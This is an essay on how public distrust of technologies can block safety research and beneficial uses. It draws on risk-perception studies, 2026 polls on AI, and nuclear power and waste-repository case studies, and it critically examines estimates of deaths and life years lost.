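# How public distrust of a technology can block its safer and beneficial uses, and what this means for AI governance

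## What public distrust is and how to tell what it cost

Public distrust of a technology is a widespread belief that those who build, sell or regulate it will not keep people safe or tell them the truth. It has contributed to opposition to nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, vaccines and self-driving cars, and it now affects artificial intelligence. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups opposed solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet with particles that reflect sunlight from high in the atmosphere. They stopped a Harvard team's planned balloon flight over northern Sweden, which would have tested equipment without releasing anything.

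The balloon flight may be an example of a collateral loss, which is safety research, testing or beneficial use that ends because people oppose other uses of a technology, or the technology as a whole. Safety research is work meant to find out how a technology can do harm, or to reduce that harm. It depends on evaluation infrastructure, meaning the sites, laboratories, computers and access that testers need. Not every blocked project is a collateral loss, since some technologies were feared for good reason and some projects would have ended even without opposition.

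### Distrust, fear, dislike and ignorance

A family living next to a chemical works may fear an explosion even if they think the managers are honest and competent. They may dislike the smell and the lorries, however honest the managers are. They may also know nothing about chlorine. Distrust is a separate belief, that the managers would hide a leak. A rough way to tell these apart is to ask what would change the family's mind. A thicker tank wall might calm their fear and a leaflet might teach them about chlorine, but if they expect the managers to lie, the leaflet and any assurances about the tank will do very little.

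*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European Food Safety Authority report, distinguishes social trust from confidence. Social trust is the judgement that an institution shares one's values and intentions, while confidence is the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should. In the model the report describes, social trust shapes confidence. If that is right, a clean safety record may not be enough to win people over, because people who think a company's aims differ from their own will judge its record less generously.

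The evidence is weak that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, though companies and governments often assume this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), on radiation, calls for better public information but warns that differences between lay people and experts can't be explained simply by how much each group knows. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and concluded that support and resistance also depend on cultural meanings, ethical concerns and people's relations with institutions. Some opposition also has little to do with perceived danger. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, argued that many Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. People who see no benefit might reject the food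 even if they trust the regulator completely.

### Why some hazards alarm people more than their death tolls

Much of what psychologists know about how people judge hazards goes back to Paul Slovic and his colleagues. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports how four groups ranked thirty activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, but professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The professionals considered X-rays riskier than the League's members did, ranking them seventh rather than twenty-second.

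The professionals' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. The lay rankings did not, because lay people meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths. When asked to estimate yearly deaths, they gave answers roughly in line with the technical ones. Slovic found that the extra meaning fell into two clusters. He called one dread, which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and endanger people who do not get their benefits. The other was the unknown, which covers harms that are invisible, new or slow to appear, and that science has not settled. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

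Accidents involving such hazards have effects far beyond their victims. A train crash that kills dozens changes few minds about trains, because passengers think they know how trains fail. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, and Slovic expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet it led to tighter regulation, heavy costs for the whole industry and stronger opposition to reactors everywhere. He argued that people took the accident as a signal about every reactor, and about whether the operators understood their own machines. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) developed this idea into a general framework for how psychological, social and cultural processes can give an event that experts rate as minor large social and economic effects.

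The ranking groups were small and American, so the exact order deserves little weight. But the gap between a hazard's deaths and the alarm it causes means that people can strongly oppose a technology even when the statistical case against it is weak, and that they may object for reasons other than the number of deaths.

### How people lose trust, and whether they regain it

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic blamed conflicts over risk on distrust of the people who manage hazards, and rejected the explanation that the public is ignorant or irrational. He thought modern politics and media routinely produce this distrust. His asymmetry principle is that people lose trust faster than they gain it.

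The evidence came from a survey in which 103 college students imagined a large nuclear power plant in their own community and read 45 invented news items about its management. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust, and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (very small effect) to 7 (very powerful effect). According to the survey's archive record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), respondents rated each item as though it were the only event. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. A cover-up of a possible safety problem moved trust far more than a year without any reported problem. The only good news that had much effect was that local citizens and environmentalists would sit on a board with legal authority to shut the plant down.

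Part of the explanation may be that a sceptic learns little from good news. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a paper on how people take advice from machines, explains that someone who trusts an adviser expects every answer to be close to the truth, so a single bad miss upsets that expectation. Someone who distrusts the adviser expects erratic answers, some of which will be right anyway, so a right answer is no surprise. Slovic pointed to another mechanism, that people who distrust something avoid it and never gain the experience that might change their minds. When a technology is still being tested, a community that refuses the test may be refusing that experience.

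The 1992 comparison was not quite fair because it set a definite event, a cover-up, against a vague condition, a year without problems. White and Eiser (2005) tested this objection in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. They found that the asymmetry weakened when the news concerned general policies rather than concrete events, and when people considered the hazard less dangerous.

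Prior opinion matters too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, presented 396 people in Britain with good and bad events involving GM food. Bad events again had more effect overall, but mostly because the British public already leaned against GM food. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted the events to suit those views. Bad news still outweighed good only among those in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers two surveys on the nuclear and food industries, also found that both existing trust in an industry and the kind of news mattered.

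Trust can also recover. In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, British trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad news, then rose sharply by 2002. What people say about trust does not always match what they do. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 experiment, people worked with an AI classifier that made errors for a period. Once the errors stopped, their joint performance with the classifier returned to its earlier level, but the trust they reported did not.

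So the principle holds best for undecided people and for hazards that they think could kill them. That still covers many cases, since undecided people often settle political disputes. But Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies from hazard to hazard and that most studies rely on surveys, which provide little evidence about cause. Distrust could correlate with opposition because it produces opposition, or because people who already oppose something come to distrust those who sell it.

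### From distrust to obstruction

Public distrust can block a technology only if someone acts on it. This can happen in four main ways, which differ a good deal in how many people they require.

Distrust blocks a technology most visibly through law. A legislature can ban an activity or declare a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, usually while officials write rules. This requires a majority, or at least politicians who fear one, and the law applies to everything its wording covers. A research exemption, which lets research, testing or another named purpose continue, can protect work that nobody meant to stop, if someone thinks to include it.

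Refusing a site or permit takes far fewer people. A council, a landowner or a licensing board can block one project in one place. But a waste laboratory needs a site, and if every suitable district refuses, the country effectively has a ban that parliament never voted for.

Lawsuits and falling demand make a product less profitable until the manufacturer decides it isn't worth selling, even though no one has banned it. Distrust is hardest to prove as a cause in these cases, because a mediocre product with a high price leaves the market in much the same way.

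A dozen activists can ruin a season's field trial in one night, whatever the rest of the country thinks, and researchers who expect more sabotage may not plant another.

### Three questions, and an invented brake

Claims of collateral loss tend to come from people who wanted the project to go ahead, so these claims should be treated with the same suspicion as those of any other interested party. Three questions help to test them.

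*What did the opponents block, and was it their target?* Sometimes a broad rule blocks a harmless use by accident. In other cases, opponents deliberately target research because they expect it to lead to the use they fear. This can still cause a loss, but the opponents did not misunderstand what they were doing, and a research exemption will not satisfy them.

The best evidence that a blocked use would have reduced harm or done good is a record from somewhere that allowed it, with results that outsiders measured. A model is weaker evidence, and a developer's forecast is weaker still.

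Every estimate of the loss caused by public distrust depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the opposition, including whether the technology would have gone ahead.

Suppose that a town refuses a permit for a test track where engineers want to develop automatic brakes for lorries. The brakes, once in use, would prevent 40 deaths a year, and each person saved would live another 30 years on average. The developer announces that the refusal has delayed the brakes by five years and so cost 200 lives. In life years lost, which is the number of people who die early multiplied by the years each would otherwise have lived, that comes to 6,000. The sum behind the claim is

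deaths from distrust = chance that the track would otherwise have opened × years of delay × deaths prevented per year

and the developer has quietly set the first term to 1.

| Assumption | Calculation | Deaths | Life years lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The track would certainly have opened, and nobody else builds one for five years | 1 × 5 × 40 | 200 | 6,000 |
| A rival track delivers the same brakes after a two-year delay | 1 × 2 × 40 | 80 | 2,400 |
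| The rival exists, and the developer had only an even chance of finding the money | 0.5 × 2 × 40 | 40 | 1,200 |
| In addition, the council had a one-in-four chance of refusing over noise alone | 0.5 × 0.75 × 2 × 40 | 30 | 900 |
| The track would certainly have opened, and other towns copy the refusal, so the delay lasts ten years | 1 × 10 × 40 | 400 | 12,000 |

The estimate ranges from 30 deaths to 400, even though every row assumes the same town vote and working brakes. Nobody can observe the chance that the track would have opened, but researchers can narrow it down using the developer's accounts from before the vote, the reasons in the council's minutes, and what happened to similar tracks in towns where no one objected. Without such evidence, a precise death toll mostly reflects its author's assumptions.

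### Distrust of AI in 2026

Polls about AI mostly measure concern, only some of which is distrust. The best-known recent figure is about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% in the same poll said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The result does not seem to depend on forcing people to choose. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing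 too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey that let people say they were not sure. Sixteen percent did, and 63% still chose too quickly.

Wording has more effect on questions about AI's overall merits. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five random-sample surveys. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. A Quinnipiac University poll in March asked whether AI will do more good or more harm, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll as in Pew's, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five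 surveys.

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the question's full history, from Pew Research Center (2026), the "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021, under a slightly different wording, and 38% in December 2022. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it has stayed within two points of that since. Gallup (2026) found more movement on a different question. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then was back at 39% in 2026.

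The most striking number in Roser's comparison needs careful interpretation. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. "Could potentially" includes remote possibilities, and people may be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely.

When pollsters ask about distrust proper, meaning doubt that the people in charge are honest and competent, the results are at least as bleak. In the March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 76% said that businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI, and 74% said that the government does not do enough to regulate it. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted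 neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. Many Americans seem to want the government to regulate AI but do not expect it to do so well. These voters may see a flat halt as safer than a complicated rule, because it leaves less to the judgement of officials.

These figures are American and do not hold for other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. General questions also hide large differences in opinion about particular uses. According to Biały and colleagues, people tend to support AI where it adds to human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of surveillance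 and be happy with AI in diagnosis, but a moratorium on AI in general would stop both.

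## Nuclear reactors: older plants and more coal after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Three accidents turned many people against nuclear power. The first was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and caught fire, spreading radioactive material over Belarus, Ukraine, Russia and much of Europe for about nine days. In March 2011 three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after a tsunami flooded it and disabled the generators that powered its emergency cooling.

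After Chernobyl and Fukushima, some countries built fewer reactors or closed working ones. They got much of their electricity from coal and gas instead, whose fumes cause heart and lung disease. Economists' estimates of the resulting deaths can be far higher than the death tolls of the accidents, but they depend on assumptions about how many reactors would have run if the public had stayed calm.

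The public had reasons for distrust. Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling people living near Chernobyl what had happened. In Japan, the chairman of an official inquiry called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster". *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) compares Fukushima Daiichi with the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and met waves of similar height. Onagawa shut down safely. It stood on higher ground, and its sea wall was 14.7 metres high, compared with 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi.

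### Reactors that democracies did not build

The largest estimate of the loss comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. The three economists used International Atomic Energy Agency records for 34 countries with nuclear plants, and divided the countries by how democratic they were in 1985. The 15 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 working reactors that year. For each country and year, the economists took the net change in the number of working reactors and estimated

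change in reactors = country's usual level + β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + other influences

Across the 34 countries, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it (β = −0.301). The fall was about 0.7 reactors a year in democracies (β = −0.696) and close to zero in the other countries. When the economists controlled for national income, the overall fall more than doubled, and the other countries also added fewer reactors a year than before.

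This method attributes to Chernobyl the effects of everything else that changed in the mid-1980s, including the collapse of oil prices in 1986. The timing is also doubtful, because growth in the number of working reactors dropped almost immediately after the accident, but a reactor takes years to license and build. In most democracies, utilities had to order a reactor in the 1970s for it to open in 1988, so part of the drop must come from decisions they made long before Chernobyl. Public alarm could still have slowed plants that were already under construction, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found longer construction delays in democracies.

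The same lag can hide any effect that Three Mile Island had on reactor construction. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), was surprised that the 1979 accident had very little effect. American reactors kept opening after 1979, but utilities had ordered them before 1974.

### Old reactors that stayed open

Demand for electricity kept growing, so operators ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older, relative to reactors elsewhere, and fell about two-thirds of a design generation behind. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all had second-generation reactors. Third-generation reactors, which first appeared in 1996, can cool themselves by gravity or natural convection if the pumps and operators fail. Engineers calculate that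 these reactors are 17 to 330 times less likely to suffer core damage.

To estimate the effect on safety, the economists used a list of nuclear accidents and incidents between 1950 and 2014 to work out how their frequency varied with a reactor's age and generation. They applied that pattern to every reactor that has ever operated. Predicted risk in democracies rose by 0.053 relative to other countries, or roughly a quarter of the average of 0.196. These figures are predictions based on the reactors' ages and designs, and they cover accidents smaller than meltdowns.

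The prediction also does not account for improvements in how people ran the old plants. After Chernobyl, engineers corrected the design faults in the other Soviet reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents. American utilities set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. According to Poberejsky and Gex, American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000, which suggests that they broke down less. Alarm about accidents therefore made some existing reactors safer while delaying better ones. Building fewer reactors also avoided some risk of meltdowns, a benefit that Makarin and colleagues could not quantify.

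### From 389 reactors to 318 million life years

To estimate the harm to health, the economists used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. Haze in the city nearest to each new nuclear plant followed no unusual trend before the plant opened, then clearly fell afterwards. The largest falls were in China. In the other countries, haze fell by about a fifth of its average level. The economists converted haze into fine-particle pollution, used an index from the University of Chicago to convert pollution into life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people exposed. They calculated that an extra plant saves 816,058 life years on average.

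The rest is short arithmetic:

0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 missing reactors

389 × 816,058 = about 317 million life years

The paper puts the total at 318 million lost life years. It attributes 141 million of these to the United States, based on a projection of 173 missing reactors, and 33 million to Britain, based on a separate projection of 40.

The calculation multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058, which is the figure for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. It also seems to count the full loss for every missing plant, however recently it would have opened, even though a gain in life expectancy builds up over a lifetime of cleaner air. If the missing reactors accumulated steadily over 38 years, the average one had been missing for only 19. The table shows how much these choices affect the result. Its last two rows are rough corrections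 that assume two reactors at each plant.

| Assumption | Calculation | Life years lost |
|---|---|---:|
| Makarin and colleagues' own figures | 389 × 816,058 | 317 million |
| Their estimate that allows for national income (0.683 fewer reactors a year) | 882 × 816,058 | 720 million |
| Two reactors at each plant | 389 ÷ 2 × 816,058 | 159 million |
| In addition, the average plant is missing for 19 years of a 75-year life | 159 million × 19 ÷ 75 | 40 million |

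Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimates "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a nuclear plant may have replaced more coal in one decade than in another. They labelled the paper preliminary, and in March 2026 Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* still listed it with the note "major revision coming". Tabarrok thinks the Chicago index gives high estimates, but he accepts that Chernobyl killed many more people by preventing reactors from being built than through radiation.

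That conclusion would hold even if the total were far off. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation. If each of them lost 50 years, that would be 200,000 life years, or 0.5% of the lowest figure in the table. But the comparison only measures the harm done by the public's fear if that fear was why the reactors were never built.

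### American orders fell before Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978. They later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to double every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock. Poberejsky and Gex add that coal plants were competing for the same customers and that the young industry was trying to expand too fast. A public power agency in Washington State tried to build five plants at three sites with three reactor designs, and defaulted on its bonds.

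The best evidence that the Three Mile Island accident mattered comes from the reactors that utilities cancelled afterwards. Between 1980 and 1984, they abandoned 32 half-built reactors. About 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident, but only three of those reactors were already under construction. A utility that abandons a half-built reactor loses what it has spent, so it needs a stronger reason than one that withdraws an order. One reason was the tighter safety rules that followed the accident, which forced engineers to change designs partway through construction. Another was high interest rates, with the standard rate banks charged their best customers passing 20% in 1980.

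It is hard to separate these causes, because a delay costs more when interest rates are high. Suppose that a utility borrows $1 billion in equal yearly instalments and pays no interest until the reactor opens. The figures are invented, but the compounding is real:

| Construction time | Interest at 5% a year | Interest at 12% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 years | $190 million | $515 million |
| 12 years | $393 million | $1,252 million |

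The longer construction time alone adds $203 million in interest at a 5% rate, and the higher rate alone adds $325 million over a six-year build. Together they add $1,062 million, about twice the sum of the separate effects. If new safety rules caused the delay and the central bank raised the rates, there is no single correct way to divide the extra interest between them.

Public opposition can raise the cost of building reactors, so cost and opposition are hard to separate as explanations. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares construction costs across American states at a time when many leading environmentalists preferred coal to nuclear power. States with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, whereas expensive land or labour would have raised both. This pattern is consistent with local opposition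 making reactors more expensive, though a correlation between states cannot prove it.

Poberejsky and Gex tried to measure the whole effect of Three Mile Island with a synthetic control. This method combines data from other countries into an artificial United States that built reactors at the same pace as the real one before 1979, then compares the two afterwards. They concluded that the country could have had 200 more reactors today, and that nuclear power on the scale they project would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020. But their estimate also includes the effects of anything else that later set the United States apart from the other countries, such as the drop in orders after 1974, which didn't affect the number of working reactors until the 1980s and 1990s.

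Their 200 reactors must be largely the same as the 173 that Makarin and colleagues say Chernobyl prevented, and the two accidents cannot each have prevented all of them. The estimates of harm also differ. If each of the 2.3 million people lost ten years of life, the total would be 23 million life years. That is about a sixth of the 141 million in the Chernobyl paper, even though Poberejsky and Gex imagine a country that runs almost entirely on nuclear power.

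Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as one of several causes of nuclear power's decline, and British history supports that view. The government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl. It dropped three more in 1989, when plans to privatise the electricity industry revealed how much nuclear power cost. Cost also led two South Carolina utilities to abandon two unfinished reactors in 2017, after long delays and overruns.

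The Three Mile Island accident probably led to the cancellation of some half-built American reactors and made it harder for orders to recover. The building boom was already over by 1975, so the accident did not end it. Chernobyl may have had more influence in countries that were still ordering reactors in 1986, but we can't tell how much from the estimate of 389.

### Companies and unions that used the fear

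Nuclear power's competitors stood to gain if people stayed afraid of it. Makarin and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether fossil fuel interests used Chernobyl to turn politicians against reactors. In the 2023 version of their paper, they had already found that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but a country with plenty of coal also has less need for reactors.

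The American evidence is more direct. The economists identified 381 fossil fuel companies that had donated to political campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other companies, their donations rose by about 40% in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident and stayed high for a decade. After Fukushima they rose again, by about 145%. The 1986 increase came from more companies donating, with no detectable rise in how much each donor gave.

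The economists then matched donations to 37,203 votes by members of Congress on bills about nuclear power. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil fuel money. The change was concentrated in close votes. Because the comparison follows the same politicians over time, differences between coal states and other states don't by themselves explain the result. But companies may also have given money to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

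Newspapers showed a similar pattern. The economists collected the three largest daily papers in each state and used ChatGPT to classify their articles on nuclear energy. Papers that had relied more on fossil fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it. A paper with twice the share of such advertising printed about a fifth more of these articles. Fossil fuel companies did not increase their advertising after Chernobyl, so they do not seem to have bought the coverage at the time. Editors may have wanted to please regular advertisers, or some of their readers may have depended on coal and oil for work.

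In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. The unions had lost a year-long strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government wanted nuclear power partly to make the country less dependent on miners. After Chernobyl, the mining unions' MPs made an extra 0.128 anti-nuclear speeches a month, or about three every two years. That increase was about six times the average MP's rate of 0.021 a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar rise. The miners' MPs also didn't start talking more about hospitals or clean water, which they might have done if they had become more worried about public health in general. Most of the increase in anti-nuclear speeches came from 1987 onwards, as a general election approached.

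These findings show that people with a commercial or political stake in coal and oil took advantage of the alarm. They do not show how many reactors this stopped. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and a central board made most of the decisions. The findings also suggest that distrust alone did not cause the harm, because lobbyists and politicians may have turned a burst of alarm into lasting policy.

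### The Integral Fast Reactor

The Integral Fast Reactor, a project at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, is the clearest case of nuclear safety research that the government stopped. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, its engineers tested a small reactor in Idaho that used liquid sodium as a coolant. They ran it at full power, disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. The temperature rose at first, but the heat made the sodium and the core's metal parts expand, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died down by itself. Later that day the engineers restarted the reactor and cut off the system that carried its heat away. The reactor shut itself down again, and neither test damaged the fuel.

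Congress ended the programme in 1994 at the Clinton administration's urging. Public fear probably played only an indirect part. The design recycled its own used fuel, which contains plutonium, and opponents such as Senator John Kerry warned that it would weaken American efforts to stop other countries from making nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that the recycling process never produced pure plutonium. The government was also trying to cut its deficit, and cheap uranium left little demand for a reactor that saved fuel. Congress had stopped funding another fast reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983, three years before Chernobyl, also over concerns about cost and weapons proliferation.

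Fear may still have weakened the project's position. No American utility was ordering reactors of any kind, so the engineers had no customer who could argue for a safer one. Opposition to existing reactors may therefore have helped to end research on a better design, but even a thriving industry might not have saved the project from the objections about plutonium. It is also unclear how much was lost. The tests showed how one small reactor handled two kinds of failure, but not what a full-sized plant would cost or how dangerous it would be if it leaked sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

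### Germany closed reactors and burned more coal

The link between accident and policy is much clearer in Germany. Angela Merkel's government had been extending the lives of the country's reactors. It suspended the extensions three days after the Fukushima accident began, and within about three months it committed to closing every reactor by 2022. About half of German nuclear capacity closed in 2011.

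*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of the 2011 reactor closures. It uses a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce in each hour, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits, and compares production with the closures to production if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people.

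The 2019 working paper had put the cost of the German phase-out at about $12 billion a year. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that $8.7 billion of this came from local air pollution, with each German life valued at $7.9 million. Dividing the air pollution cost by the value per life gives about 1,100 deaths a year.

Several changes could explain the lower figure in 2022. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes data up to 2019 and an allowance for renewable energy that Germany built faster because of the closures. The allowance lowers the estimated cost because it counts some wind and solar power as a replacement for nuclear power. The switch from dollars to euros explains a little more of the difference. The value placed on a life can also matter as much as anything in the electricity model, because halving it halves the estimated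 cost of every death.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. Makarin and colleagues cite a yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 20,000 for older American reactors. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, so at that rate the chance of core damage in at least one of them would have been about 1 in 2,500 a year. To justify €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost

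€3 billion × 2,500 = €7.5 trillion

The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, which is less than €200 billion. At that cost, accident risk would justify the closures only if accidents were about 40 times as likely as the engineers estimated. By 2011 there had been three major accidents in roughly 14,500 years of reactor operation, about four times the engineers' rate. So even someone who distrusts the engineers and uses the historical rate instead would find it hard to justify the closures on accident risk alone, unless they expected an accident in densely populated Germany to cost much more.

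Defenders of the phase-out also argue that closing reactors reduces nuclear waste, for which Germany has no permanent repository. They add that Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. If a later government would have closed them anyway, Fukushima only brought the date forward, and the estimated cost should cover fewer years. Defenders also point out that German renewable output has grown by more than nuclear output has fallen. Critics reply that if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead.

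The amount of extra carbon dioxide the closures caused depends partly on what replaced the nuclear electricity. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the closures had caused 950 million tonnes of extra emissions by March 2026. It attributes almost all of the replacement electricity to fossil fuels, mostly coal. Jarvis and colleagues attributed a substantial share to imports, so WePlanet's total may be too high.

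Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. He suggests people may not have known the harm it did, since a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. But German opposition to nuclear power dates from the 1970s and helped give rise to the Green party, so better information might not have changed many minds. In April 2026 Peter Altmaier, Merkel's environment minister in 2012 and 2013, was still defending the decision.

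### Japan and the price of electricity

Japan's reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections after the Fukushima accident. They stayed shut because local leaders and a new safety regulator would not let them restart, and utilities bought fossil fuels to replace their power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that the switch raised electricity prices, people then used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather.

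The 2019 paper concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. In a research brief explaining the comparison, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and cited projections of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They wrote that deaths from higher prices would probably exceed these within four years if the effect they had measured held for the whole country. The abstract of the published study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reported extra deaths during cold weather but no longer made the comparison.

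Most of the accident deaths in that comparison came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution against radiation, so the study partly compares the harm from two responses to the accident. The government could have kept the reactors closed and helped poorer households pay for heating, so some of the deaths after the shutdown came from how Japan handled it and might have been avoided.

Distrust of Japan's reactors was reasonable just after the accident, because the plant's owners could have prevented it. A halt for inspections might have revealed the same weakness at other plants. Keeping reactors shut after inspectors had found them safe is harder to defend. The studies do not separate the deaths before such an inspection from those after it.

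### Governments change their minds

Several governments have turned back towards nuclear power. South Korea had put its phase-out on hold by 2022. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and that month President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear power in the United States.

The American approach could revive distrust. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering notes that a few weeks after the orders, Trump fired Chris Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. She also cites a report that a government staff member working on nuclear rules told others to assume the commission would do whatever they told it to. Support for nuclear power has grown, partly because of climate change. But if people come to think politicians control the safety regulator, an accident that would once have led to an inspection could lead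 to another shutdown.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the country's nuclear phase-out a mistake but has since called it irreversible. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, and their owners have begun to dismantle them.

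## Nuclear waste: test drilling and underground laboratories that communities refused

A country that gives up nuclear power still has to do something with its used fuel, which stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years. Most countries with reactors plan to bury it in a repository, a network of tunnels several hundred metres underground that workers would fill, seal and leave. By December 2026, nobody had buried used fuel from power stations in one.

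In several countries, residents and councils stopped engineers from testing the rock. The residents usually understood that a borehole contains no waste and might show that a site is unsafe, but they objected because a company that found suitable rock would probably return to bury waste there. The blocked tests are therefore a less clear case of collateral loss than they seem.

### Why engineers have to dig

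The main danger is groundwater, which could slowly corrode the containers after a repository is sealed, dissolve some of the waste and carry it up to wells and rivers. In *Assessor's Report* (1996), Colin Knipe, an engineering geologist who advised a British planning inquiry, reviewed two decades of guidance on choosing a site. Every document listed the need for rock that geologists can measure well enough to predict where water will flow and how long it will take, and most ranked this need first or second. Flow is easiest to predict in uniform rock with few faults. Metal canisters and clay packing also help contain the waste, but Knipe reasoned that burying it deep only makes sense if the rock provides much of the protection.

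Geologists start with surveys and boreholes from the surface, which can rule out a bad site but rarely prove that a site is good. In hard rock, most water moves through fractures, and a vertical hole a few centimetres wide can pass between two steep fractures without touching either. More holes help, though each one is also a possible new path for water. In a tunnel at the depth of the repository, geologists can map the fractures on the walls, inject a tracer and time its arrival, and heat the rock as the waste would. Scientists can develop these methods in a laboratory elsewhere, but measurements there don't show how water moves through the rock at a proposed site.

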